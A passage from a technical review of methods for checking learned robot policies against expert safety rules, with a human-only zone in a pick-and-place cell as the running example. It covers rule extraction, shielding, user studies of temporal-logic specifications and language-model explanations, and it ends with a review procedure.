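Two rules can match even if they contradict each other. For example, a robot may be allowed to cross the zone when no one is in it. The rules "if carrying, x = 2, y = 1 and the zone is empty, go east" and "if carrying, x = 2, y = 1 and a person is in the zone, go east" share three of their five distinct conditions. Their score is exactly 0.6, so they count as a match, although the second rule sends the gripper towards a person.

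Comparing actions avoids these errors, but the result, like fidelity, depends on which states the engineer counts. The learned policy picks the expert's action in 15 of the 16 cells that the expert rules cover (94 per cent) and in 9 of 9 on the normal route. The single disagreement leads into the zone, which neither figure shows, so a list of the states where the actions differ is more useful than either percentage. For a larger workspace, a solver can produce that list from the expert rules and the recovered tree, without using the network.

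### Four agents in Wumpus World

Pawlicki and colleagues at Gdańsk University of Technology compared a hand-written program with three neural networks. All four played Wumpus World, a textbook puzzle on a 4-by-4 grid with three pits, a monster called the Wumpus and a bar of gold. An agent dies if it enters a cell with a pit or the living Wumpus. It cannot see these cells in advance, but it senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the Wumpus. To win, it must fetch the gold and climb out where it came in. The pits resemble forbidden zones, except that the agent must work out where they are.

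The hand-written program, the logic agent, records what it senses in each cell, deduces which neighbouring cells must be safe, and then selects an action using twelve if-then lines. Pawlicki and colleagues trained the networks with Q-learning. The baseline network lost 1,000 points for dying and gained 1,000 for escaping with the gold. For the explorative network, they cut the penalty for dying to 100, raised the reward for winning to 10,000 and increased the reward for visiting new cells. The memory network had the same rewards and also received maps of where it had sensed a breeze, a stench or a wall.

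Each agent played 10,000 games on the same maps, about 2 per cent of which had no path to the gold. The researchers then fitted a decision tree to the recorded decisions of each agent, including the logic agent, and turned every path through a tree into a rule. The published counts for the baseline and explorative networks are consistent with the printed rules only if matching rules must also give the same action.

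| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Rules | Rules that match the logic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic agent | 50.75% | 100% | 9 | – |
| Baseline network | 31.54% | 71.74% | 12 | 4 |
| Explorative network | 38.03% | 78.98% | 12 | 5 |
| Memory network | 45.22% | 85.15% | 13 | 7 |

From these results, Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that closer alignment with the logic agent's rules goes together with better performance. Their own experiment with larger grids contradicts this:

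| Grid | Memory network's rules that match | Memory network: won | Memory network: survived | Logic agent: won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 7 of 15 | 43.66% | 85.20% | 49.99% |
| 5 × 5 | 12 of 16 | 27.60% | 86.25% | 55.58% |
| 6 × 6 | 15 of 17 | 19.36% | 86.39% | 60.53% |
| 7 × 7 | 16 of 17 | 15.21% | 87.69% | 64.43% |

As the share of matching rules rose from under half to 94 per cent, the network's win rate fell by two thirds. On the largest grid, nearly all its rules matched those of an agent that never died, but it still died in 12 per cent of games. If the pits had been human-only zones, the overlap would have falsely reassured the engineer.

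The printed rules help explain this. The logic agent's only rule for moving forward requires that the agent has left the entrance and senses no bump, breeze, stench or glitter. The matching rule from the memory network has the same five conditions plus two more: the agent has no gold and has just heard a scream. The similarity is 5/7, which easily counts as a match. But an agent hears a scream only when it kills the Wumpus, and the memory network's tree gives "turn" in the same situation without a scream. The two agents therefore behave differently in nearly all the situations the logic agent's rule covers.

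Counting only pairs with the same action also excludes some of the most informative pairs. At the entrance without gold, the logic agent's tree gives "turn" and the explorative network's tree gives "move", although their conditions have a similarity of 3/4. An engineer should look at such pairs first, because the two agents respond differently to almost the same description.

The trees are another source of error. Each predicted only about 70 per cent of its agent's decisions in a held-out fifth of the records. Pawlicki and colleagues gave the trees only what an agent sensed at that moment, so the logic agent's tree lacked the deductions that the agent bases its choices on. At the start of a game, the agent stands at the entrance, has no gold and senses nothing. The tree's action here is "turn", which does not change what the agent senses, so an agent that followed the tree would keep turning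 on the spot until the 100-step limit, whereas the real logic agent wins half its games.

The number of rules also varied, with the same logic agent producing 9 in one experiment and 7 in another on grids of the same size. Pawlicki and colleagues call the extracted rules "a partial and potentially biased snapshot" of what the networks learned. An engineer who already has written rules should compare them as written instead of passing them through a tree.

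The study did find one clear behavioural difference. After bumping into a wall, the logic agent turns, but the baseline network turned in only 83 of 2,030 cases and otherwise pushed against the wall again. Pawlicki and colleagues suggest that the network learned to take a small, certain penalty rather than risk turning towards a pit. The penalty was 5 points for a bump and 1,000 for dying. This difference was found by counting how often the network took each action after a bump. The similarity score could hardly have revealed it, because a rule with one condition ("if bump, turn") scores at most 1/2 against any longer rule.

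### Rule templates with blanks for a solver

Experts often know the form of a rule but not its numbers. For example, an expert may know that a robot should drive fast if the aisle is probably clear, but not how probable is enough. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) presents XPOMCP, a method in which the expert writes a rule template with blanks for the numbers and a solver fills them in from recorded decisions.

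The decisions come from a planner called POMCP, which simulates many possible futures at each step and picks the action with the best average result. Its policy is as hard to read as a neural network's, although POMCP does not learn it by training. The robot's exact state is uncertain, so each decision is recorded as an action and a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. XPOMCP works from these records alone, so it should also work on a learned policy.

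For each recorded decision, the solver receives the condition "the rule fits this decision, or the decision is an exception". It then chooses the thresholds that leave the fewest exceptions, breaking ties in favour of those closest to the recorded behaviour. The expert can also set hard limits on the thresholds, which apply whatever the records contain.

Many exceptions lie just beyond a threshold and reflect only the simplicity of the rule. To find the serious ones, XPOMCP generates 1,000 random beliefs that satisfy the rule and measures how far the exception's belief is from the nearest of them. It uses the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions P and Q,

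H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² )

which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no state in common. XPOMCP flags an exception as an unexpected decision if this distance reaches a chosen value τ.

In the example cell, a template might be "in columns 1 and 2, go east if and only if y ≥ u". Suppose the log contains 2,000 cycles with one slip. With u = 3, the only exception among 8,001 decisions is the move east from (2,2), whereas with u = 2, the 2,000 moves north from (1,2) would all be exceptions. The solver therefore returns u = 3 and flags the faulty decision. If no slip occurred, which has a probability of about 0.37 over 2,000 cycles, it would flag nothing.

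A more flexible template can hide the fault even when the log contains it. If the engineer allows a separate threshold for each column, the solver sets u = 2 for column 2, and the rule then fits every decision, including the move into the zone. The engineer can still notice that the threshold should have been 3. Alternatively, the engineer can make u ≥ 3 a hard limit from the start, which makes the decision at (2,2) an exception again.

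Mazzi and colleagues tested XPOMCP in four simulated tasks, into which they introduced errors by giving the planner poor settings. One is a puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind two doors before opening one. It is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, so every mistake is known. They compared XPOMCP with isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual records that uses no expert knowledge. The F1-scores for finding the mistakes were as follows:

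| Share of decisions that were mistakes | F1-score, XPOMCP | F1-score, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 2% | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 24% | 0.980 | 0.437 |

Isolation forest flags rare records, so it fails when a quarter of all decisions are wrong. It also does badly when mistakes are very rare, because most rare records are harmless. The expert's template helps in both cases. However, Mazzi and colleagues chose the best setting for each method by its score on the test data, which an engineer could not do without already knowing which decisions are wrong.

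In another task, a robot drives along a path divided into segments. At high speed, the probability of a collision is 2.8 per cent on a clear segment, 11 per cent on a lightly obstructed one and 25 per cent on a heavily obstructed one. The template was "drive fast if and only if the probability of a clear segment is at least x₁ or the probability of heavy obstruction is at most x₂". From 3,500 decisions by a slightly mistuned planner, the solver found x₁ = 0.910 and x₂ = 0.011. The rule had 33 exceptions, of which XPOMCP flagged 4. In the worst of these, the planner drove fast even though it assigned about equal probabilities to all three conditions.

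The template had to keep the risk of a collision below 5 per cent, and Mazzi and colleagues calculated a worst case of 3.3 per cent. Their calculation assumes that both thresholds hold, but the template joins them with "or", so only one has to. A robot that is certain of light obstruction gives heavy obstruction a probability of 0, so under the rule it drives fast at a collision risk of 11 per cent. The robot may never be that certain in practice, but an expert can easily write a template that permits more than intended, and fitting its thresholds does not correct this.

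Fitting can also adapt the expert's rule to a bad policy. As Mazzi and colleagues made the planner's setting worse, x₁ fell from 0.911 to 0.828 and x₂ rose from 0.007 to 0.070, so the rule allowed fast driving on weaker evidence. Failed runs rose from 0 to 31 in 100. XPOMCP still flagged 171 decisions, but it compared them with a more permissive rule than it had derived from the well-tuned planner.

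Mazzi and colleagues also used the fitted rules as a shield. Before each decision, the shield removes the actions that the rules forbid, and the planner chooses among the rest. If no action is left, the robot takes a safe default action, such as listening again in the tiger puzzle. The results below are average returns, meaning the reward a run collects, with later rewards counting for less:

| Task | Planner setting | Without shield | With shield | Decisions altered |
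|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | badly mistuned | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Rock collecting | too few simulations | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 |
| Driving | well tuned | 24.72 | 26.05 | 7 |
| Driving | slightly mistuned | 18.03 | 22.68 | 12 |
| Driving | badly mistuned | 0.69 | 1.64 | 171 |
| Battery charging | badly mistuned | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 |

In the tiger puzzle, Mazzi and colleagues fitted the shield to the records of a planner that often opened a door too early, yet the shield still restored the return of the best policy. The template covered every action in that puzzle, and the expert had set a minimum confidence of 90 per cent for opening a door. In the driving task, the template covered only fast driving, so the shield could not correct bad decisions at lower speeds. The improvement for the badly mistuned planner was not statistically significant.

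The shield does not enforce the rules exactly, because it also permits an action if the belief is within τ of satisfying its rule. One recorded decision to drive fast had a distance of 0.041 and a collision risk of about 5.05 per cent, just above the limit. With τ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the shield would permit it. That may be acceptable for a speed limit based on estimates, but a shield for a human-only zone should not permit actions that narrowly break its rule.

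### Rules taken from demonstrations

Some people can do a task well without being able to write down how. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations* (Müller, Böcking and Färber, 2022) derives rules from recorded behaviour instead. The method fits a decision tree to the demonstrations and follows each path from the top until the conditions so far have enough support and confidence to form a rule. Support is the share of all recorded states to which the rule applies, and confidence is the share of those states in which the expert took the rule's action. A safety layer then replaces any action that violates a rule.

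Müller and colleagues used trained agents, not people, as the "experts" and recorded 15,000 steps for each of several simulated control tasks. They compared the complete set of rules with a filtered set that required a support of 0.5 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent. They then let the safety layer correct an untrained agent that acted at random. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the agent scored between 8 and 95 on its own. With the complete rules, it matched the expert in many episodes, although its score sometimes dropped to 167. The rules also helped in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, but the results varied more.

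Some failures in LunarLander came from the expert, which tried to reach the landing pad even from far away. The rules reproduced this habit and forced the untrained agent into risky manoeuvres that ended in crashes, when it could have landed safely elsewhere. The expert had not mastered a third task, controlling a two-legged walking robot, and the rules brought no improvement there. Müller and colleagues conclude that the rules can prevent every wrong decision only if the demonstrations cover all critical states, and only the expert can verify that they do.

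Their filter would be a poor choice for finding the fault in the example cell. In a log of 2,000 cycles with one slip, only 1 of the 18,000 decisions is made at (2,2), so a rule about that position would have one-ninetieth of the support the filter requires. The method would also stop before reaching such a rule, because it would accept the rule "if x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 2, go north". That rule fits all but three of the 4,003 decisions to which it applies, and those three come after the slip. Its confidence is 99.9 per cent, well above the minimum.

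A person who guided the arm through normal runs would not demonstrate what to do at (2,2) either. Müller and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations specifically for critical situations. The engineer could place the gripper at (2,2), (4,1) and (4,2) in turn and ask an experienced operator to bring the part to the target from there.

### A warehouse robot and the expected rules

The study closest to the case of a robot working among people is Iucci's (2021) master's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, written with Ericsson. Iucci trained a network to adjust the speed of a mobile robot in a simulated warehouse with people, shelves and other obstacles. The network multiplies the navigation system's speed command by a factor between 0 and 1.4. Iucci used Hayes and Shah's question-and-answer method to explain the network.

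He reduced the state to the distance of the nearest obstacle and the robot's speed, each with three levels, and looked up the most frequent action in each of the nine combinations. A few sentences were then enough to describe the complete policy. The robot stops if the obstacle is in the critical zone, within about 0.3 m, and slows down if it is in the warning zone, up to about 0.6 m away. If the obstacle is farther away, the robot keeps its speed when it is slow and speeds up otherwise.

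Iucci compared this summary with what he would expect of a good policy. Most of it matched, except that he expected a slow robot with free space around it to speed up, and he proposed changing the reward to correct this. The summary of an earlier version with little training was alarming because it described the robot speeding up when it was already fast and an obstacle was in the critical zone. The percentages behind that description are all multiples of 1/33, so it may rest on as few as 33 decisions.

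The frequencies for the trained policy give a different picture from the sentences:

| Situation | Summary | Stop | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle critical, robot slow | stop | 38% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Obstacle critical, medium speed | stop | 57% | 18% | 14% | 11% |
| Obstacle critical, robot fast | stop | 47% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Obstacle far, robot slow | keep speed | 6% | 30% | 33% | 31% |

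The one mismatch Iucci identified depends on a difference of less than two percentage points between "keep speed" and "speed up". The sentence about stopping matched his expectations, but it describes fewer than half the decisions made with an obstacle in the critical zone. When the robot was moving fast, it kept its speed or accelerated in 30 per cent of those decisions. Someone who compared only the sentences would miss this dangerous behaviour and correct the harmless mismatch instead.

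These frequencies may make the final policy look worse than it was, because Iucci excluded the robot's random trial actions but still collected the data while it was learning. The summary also leaves out the direction of the obstacle, so some decisions to speed up may have moved the robot away from it.

He did not write down his expectations as rules beforehand. Anyone who reads a fluent summary first can easily come to believe they expected what it says all along. The engineer in the example cell avoids this by writing the expert rules before seeing the recovered ones.

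### How far this evidence is from a pick-and-place cell

No published study appears to have compared expert-written rules with rules recovered from a learned pick-and-place policy near a human-only zone. None of the four studies above involves a robot arm or a load, and all their results come from simulation. Pawlicki and colleagues used a grid like the one in the example cell, but their agents had to discover where the danger was. The driving robot in Mazzi and colleagues' experiments used a planner instead of a learned policy, and Iucci's robot chose its speed but not its path.

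Some of the findings still apply. The errors in the Jaccard score follow from its definition and would occur with any robot. The same is true of filters that remove rare states. But detection rates and shielding gains depend on the task and may be quite different for an arm. *ConceptTree* used data from a real arm, but its tree learned from expert choices of skill, so it could not serve as an independent comparison with the expert. Corsi and colleagues instead added expert rules to the training of a simulated wheeled robot, where success rose from 87 to about 95 per cent.

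The four studies also do not show whether two engineers would write the same rules for one cell, or whether comparing rules reveals faults that a direct check of the policy would miss. In the example, both methods find the fault at (2,2), but only the comparison shows that the expert has no rule for (4,2).

### Who is right when the rules differ

Before deciding between the expert and the policy, the engineer should run the network in the disputed state to check that the two really disagree. The recovered rule may mispredict the policy's action, as the trees in the Wumpus World study did in about three decisions out of ten.

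If the difference is real, the safety requirement takes precedence over both sets of rules. At (2,2) the policy's action leads into the human-only zone and the expert's does not, so the policy is wrong, even though its route to the target is two moves shorter.

The right action at cell (4,2) is less clear. The expert rules do not cover this cell, and the policy moves east, which leads to the target without touching the zone. In the example, however, a loaded gripper reaches (4,2) only by crossing the zone, so its presence there means something has already gone wrong. The engineer could add the policy's move to the expert rules, but stopping the robot and having someone inspect it may be better than finishing the delivery. The recovered rule shows what the policy does in a situation the engineer overlooked, but the engineer still has to decide what the robot should do there.

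The expert rules and the policy can also share an error. They match at every step of the normal run, but neither allows for the 300 mm part, which can reach into the zone on that route. Comparing them cannot reveal this, so the engineer should also test the expert rules against the requirement.

Where both actions are safe, a difference between the rules may reflect only two ways of doing the task. Müller and colleagues trained new agents for CartPole and counted how often they followed two rule sets mined from the expert, a complete set that prescribes an action for every state and a filtered set. Violations of both sets decreased with training, but compliance approached 95 per cent only with the filtered set. The new agents had learned the task independently, so their actions did not have to match the expert's in every state. An engineer who writes rules for comparison should therefore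 list all acceptable actions for a state, or leave the choice open where it does not matter.

Expert-written rules and recovered rules sometimes carry different risks. The logic agent in Wumpus World moved only to cells it could prove safe, so in about half its games it circled among known cells until time ran out. The memory network took more chances. It won in fewer steps, averaging 15 compared with 23, but died in 15 per cent of games. Some players might accept that trade in a game, but an engineer whose robot works near a person's hands should prefer the agent that gets stuck.

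The number of disagreements can help the engineer locate the mistake. Mazzi and colleagues give the example of a template that wrongly requires the robot to drive fast only in heavily obstructed segments. This template produces many severe exceptions, including decisions to drive fast when the robot is 99 per cent sure the way is clear. A correct template with an occasionally faulty planner produces fewer exceptions. This is only a rule of thumb, since a systematically faulty policy also disagrees with a correct rule many times. The engineer has to replay some of the flagged decisions in a simulator and then correct the policy, the expert rule or the template.

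## Having people judge a policy from its explanations

A program can list the states in which recovered rules and expert rules differ, but a person, such as an engineer, safety officer or cell operator, usually decides whether the policy is acceptable. Recovered rules help with this decision only if that person can tell a safe set from an unsafe one, which researchers have mostly taken for granted. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

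### Judging whether a formula is safe

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw the map of a grid game in which a blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Next to the map was a signal temporal logic specification that restricted how the blue team could move. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

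- every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- no plan can satisfy it;
- some plan satisfies it and still loses.

An engineer has a similar task when deciding from recovered rules whether the gripper will stay out of the zone, because both must consider every run the rules allow.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned extra money for each correct answer. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

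Most of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which participants accepted an invalid specification. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong when a plan could satisfy the specification and still lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan. An engineer would make the same mistake by approving the rules after checking only that the normal run from (1,1) avoids the zone.

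The format made no measurable difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Longer or more deeply nested formulas were not measurably harder either, but all the formulas were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols). People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. They were also very confident, and about as confident when wrong as when right, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review is correct.

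A year later, at the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They recruited 55 people for a similar game and asked each to judge ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers. Two other groups also had to draw paths for the robot. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won the game. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

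| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 15 percentage points above random guessing, compared with 12 in the first study. The raw figures of 65 and 45 per cent are further apart because guessing between the second study's two answers already gives 50 per cent. The second study also used longer formulas and left out eight people who had given up, so the two results are not directly comparable. It found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, which may mean that the tendency to approve depends on how the question is asked.

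The drawings help to explain why the extra work achieved so little. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. Correct drawings could also mislead, because three winning paths do not rule out a fourth that loses. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. In the example cell, a reviewer could correctly trace the learned policy from (1,1), (1,4) and (4,3), see the part arrive safely each time and still not know whether it would do so from (2,2).

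One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and look for a way it could happen. A single losing path shows that the robot can be caught, while ruling that out requires checking every path.

### Learning a policy from examples

People can also learn how a policy behaves by watching it. Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, let 24 participants study a robot that sorts coloured blocks into two bins. A program selected informative examples of the robot's decisions, and participants could set up their own. Half saw only animations, while the others could also experiment with the physical robot. Everyone then predicted what the robot would do in new situations.

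In situations of the kind the robot was designed for, the animation group scored 97 per cent and the other group 100 per cent, although participants had seen examples of only about 50 to 60 of the roughly 80,000 possible states. Qian and Unhelkar also tested situations that the robot's software does not represent, such as two objects in one place or a change in the lighting. There the animation group scored 75 per cent and the other group 81 per cent. This difference is less than one of the 15 questions per person and was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), so the study does not establish that access to the physical robot helps people predict its behaviour.

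These scores are much higher than those for temporal logic, but the task was easier. Participants predicted single decisions, and the policy followed a fixed order of preference, with tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green ones. Anyone who worked out that order could predict almost every decision. The learned policy in the example cell is also regular, except at (2,2). A person who learned its pattern and missed only that exception would score 94 per cent on a test of all 18 permitted cells.

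In some test questions, participants had to arrange the blocks so that the robot would perform a given action, rather than predict what it would do. Qian and Unhelkar did not report separate scores for these inverse questions, but the format suits a safety review. "Find a cell from which the gripper will move into the zone" makes the reviewer search for a fault, unlike "What will the gripper do at (1,2)?" Participants who had the physical robot also devised tests that were impossible in the animation. One replaced the green blocks with a green packet of gum, and another put a shoe on the table.

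It is less clear whether studying mistakes makes people better at this. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of two simulated grid robots. One group saw incorrect paths based on common misunderstandings, explained what was wrong and drew the correct ones. A second group predicted the robot's path and explained their reasoning, and a third only predicted it. Thirty of the 39 returned for a second test a day or so later.

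The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Narayan nevertheless claims in the abstract that the incorrect examples and the explanations improved people's memory of the policy. Both groups improved slightly between the two tests while the third group got worse, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths). With 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect, so the method may still work. In pilot sessions, participants often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A reviewer who asks only for the runs they expect may likewise feel well informed.

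### Explanations written by a language model

Many readers find a tree path such as "x ≤ 4, y ≤ 2, go north" hard to follow, but a language model can turn it into ordinary sentences. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* by fitting a decision tree to the agent's behaviour, extracting the conditions that lead to its action in the current state, and giving these to a language model along with a description of the task.

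In a test of the explanations, 29 people watched agents search a building for victims and clear rubble. They predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations based on the tree path, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model wrote from sample states and actions instead of a tree. These figures suggest that people predicted less accurately with the sample-based explanations than with none. Explanations from the tree path and from a human expert led to similar accuracy.

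Language models also invent content. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false or illogical statements, and found no significant link between the marked statements and the actual errors. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 10. These data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that people cannot reliably detect invented content, but they do show that nobody should assume readers will catch the errors. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and had still rated it as equally good or better.

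The tree path reduced invented content, but it contains only the conditions for the current action, which may reveal little about the next one. For agents that put rescue first and were one step from their current goal, the language model correctly predicted the next action in only 40 per cent of cases. In the example, an accurate explanation at (2,3) would be that the robot is moving east past the zone towards the target, but this would not help anyone foresee what happens if the gripper slips.

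An explanation can also describe the tree accurately but be wrong about the policy. At (2,2), the 7-node tree gives "north", so the language model might write that the robot moves up to get around the zone, when the policy moves it east, into the zone. If the engineer can query the network, a program can easily catch this by comparing the two actions first and withholding the text if they differ.

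### Asking why the robot will not enter the zone

A reviewer can also test a policy by telling the robot to do something forbidden and examining its reason for refusing. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes this for a wheeled robot that inspects drums of nuclear waste. An inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. The software tries out the instruction without moving the robot and reports which condition blocks it. This works because the design leaves high-level decisions to a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The paper gives worked examples, but Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

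A neural network has no such list of conditions. A reviewer can still ask it for its action in any state and see whether it would make the forbidden move. These are the results for the five moves into the zone in the example cell:

| Forbidden move | Learned policy's action | Refused? | What follows without a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| East from (2,1) | north | yes | enters the zone on the next move |
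| East from (2,2) | east | no | is in the zone at (3,2) |
| South from (3,3) | east | yes | reaches the target |
| West from (4,1) | east | yes | reaches the target |
| West from (4,2) | east | yes | reaches the target |

The policy refuses four of the five moves. A reviewer who tests three of the five at random has a 40 per cent chance of seeing only refusals. The refusal at (2,1) is especially misleading, because it only delays the entry by one move.

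A correct refusal in one state does not show that the robot will refuse in others, because the network works out its action for each state separately. Training may have produced similar responses in neighbouring cells, but the network has no stored rule "never enter the zone" to guarantee them. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design, a refusal is stronger evidence because the same rule applies at every waypoint, although it still depends on the robot's map being correct. With a network, there are quickly too many states to ask about by hand. If one in 1,000 states near the zone is faulty, questions about 50 random states have a 95 per cent chance of missing every faulty one.

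The reviewer needs to test the reason for a refusal separately. For the refusal at (2,1), the 7-node tree gives only the rule "x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 2, so go north", which does not mention the zone. The reviewer can check whether the zone affects the decision by moving it in the simulator and repeating the question. If the zone covered (3,3) and (3,4) instead, the learned policy would still send the gripper through (3,3), because its only input is the gripper's cell. This would show that its earlier refusals did not depend on the zone's position, even though they matched it.

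If a planner chooses the route, contrastive questions such as "Why this path and not that one?" can reveal more about the reason for its choice. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, describes a planner that answers them. The user enters the path they expected. If it breaks a constraint, the planner finds the nearest path that does not, and then reports whether its own path is better by the measure it optimizes. When the planner finds no path, another of their methods removes different combinations of constraints and solves the problem again to identify which ones were responsible.

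Whether a planner treats a human-only zone as a cost or a constraint is critical. Suppose a planner for the example cell counts 1 for each move and adds 5 for entering the zone. From (1,1), the route through row 3 totals 8 and the direct route totals 4 + 5 = 9. The planner avoids the zone, and the correct explanation is that the detour has the lower total. If someone then leaves a box at (3,3), the shortest route outside the zone runs through row 4 and totals 10, so the planner sends the gripper through the zone. A planner that treated the zone as a constraint would take row 4. Both planners avoid the zone before the box is there, so the reviewer needs to know their reasons to tell which one to accept.

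Brandão and colleagues showed four types of explanation to 29 experienced roboticists, whose median satisfaction with each type was 6 out of 7. The roboticists rated the explanations they got from their usual planners at 4. Nobody tested whether the four types helped them judge a planner correctly, and Zhang and colleagues' interviews show that people can like an explanation they know is wrong.

### Proving that no permitted route exists

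When a robot refuses a whole task, the reviewer cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the robot was right to refuse or failed to find a route that exists. Li, Siva and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, using a mobile robot in a simulated medical building. The robot must keep 1 to 1.5 m away from people, depending on the room, so that it does not overhear or record them. The planner treats the privacy regions around people as obstacles, like walls.

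While one part of the program searches for a path, another tries to prove that there is none:

1. It sorts the free points found so far into those connected to the goal and those that are not.
2. It trains a classifier to draw a boundary between the two groups.
3. It turns the boundary into a closed polygon.
4. It checks that every side of the polygon lies entirely inside obstacles or privacy regions.

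If the last check succeeds, every path to the goal must cross a forbidden area. The polygon, drawn on the map, also shows the user where the route is blocked.

In 450 simulated trials with people in random positions, the program found 425 paths and 25 proofs. A proof took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.07 seconds for a path. Li and colleagues assumed that people stand still and that the robot can move in any direction regardless of its momentum. They did not test whether users understand the polygons.

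Whether a refusal is correct depends on which cells count as forbidden. If someone puts a pallet at (3,4) in the example cell and the reviewer asks for a delivery from (1,1) to (5,1), the route through row 3 is still open under the original zone, so the robot would be wrong to refuse. If the zone is enlarged by one cell for the 300 mm part, the pallet closes the last gap and a refusal is correct. The reviewer can use a proof that no allowed route exists as the answer key for this question. The proof covers every path for that start, goal and layout, but it does not show what the learned policy will do, and a policy that has never encountered a blocked route may carry on into the zone.

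### An agent that explains itself to a critic

The reviewer's verdict on an explanation can also serve as training data. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a loop in which a learning system gives an explanation and a critic, either a person or a program, accepts or rejects it.

Their version of the loop checks a learned reward function. In one example, a self-driving car is trained on recordings of drivers stopping for pedestrians walking dogs. Several reward functions fit these recordings. One rewards stopping for a pedestrian or a dog. Another rewards stopping only for the two together, so a car that learned it might not stop for a dog alone. The critic asks the system to explain its reward in a situation from the recordings. The explanation gives a weight of 0.5 to "pedestrian and dog together" but only 0.15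 to "dog", which reveals the problem before the car meets a dog alone. The critic rejects the explanation, the system offers one from another reward function that fits the recordings, and the critic picks the better of the two. The system updates its estimate of the reward function and repeats the process until its explanations pass in all the test situations.

The update follows Bayes' rule. With D for the recordings and C for the critic's feedback, the probability of a reward function R is

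P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

In the simplest version, P(C | R) is zero for every reward function that conflicts with any of the critic's answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the explanation consists of those weights, which are the same in every state, so one exact explanation from the critic determines the reward. If the critic instead chooses between two random explanations, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so 7 comparisons rule out about 99 per cent of them.

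*REVEALE*, an earlier paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, tested the loop in five small domains. The later paper reports that rewards learned with feedback on explanations ranked runs in new situations more accurately than rewards learned from the recordings alone. The resulting policies also avoided risky areas better in most of the domains.

The method assumes that the critic's feedback is accurate. It assigns zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the correct function. A critic who is right 95 per cent of the time would have a 0.70 probability of getting all 7 comparisons right. At 65 per cent, the accuracy Hurley and colleagues measured for a different task, the probability would be 0.05. A version for more complex rewards replaces exclusion with a softer penalty, which should tolerate mistakes better.

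A correct reward also doesn't guarantee a correct policy, since a network trained on a reward that heavily penalises the zone could still pick "east" at (2,2). So the loop can improve a learned robot's training objective, but the engineer must still check the resulting policy.

### A review procedure with planted faults

These studies suggest dividing the work so that people do not have to search many states. None of them tested the following procedure as a whole.

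1. **Run the automatic checks first.** A program tests every forbidden move that the model contains and replays any counterexample with the actual policy. It also compares the surrogate's action with the network's in every state the reviewer will see.
2. **Show the reviewer the difficult cases.** These include all failures and the permitted runs that come closest to the zone. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such near misses automatically, although they have not tested whether this helps.
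3. **Ask for a violation.** The reviewer should look for a start, a slip or a change in the layout that would bring the gripper into the zone. "Does this look safe?" invites the reviewer to stop at the first safe run.
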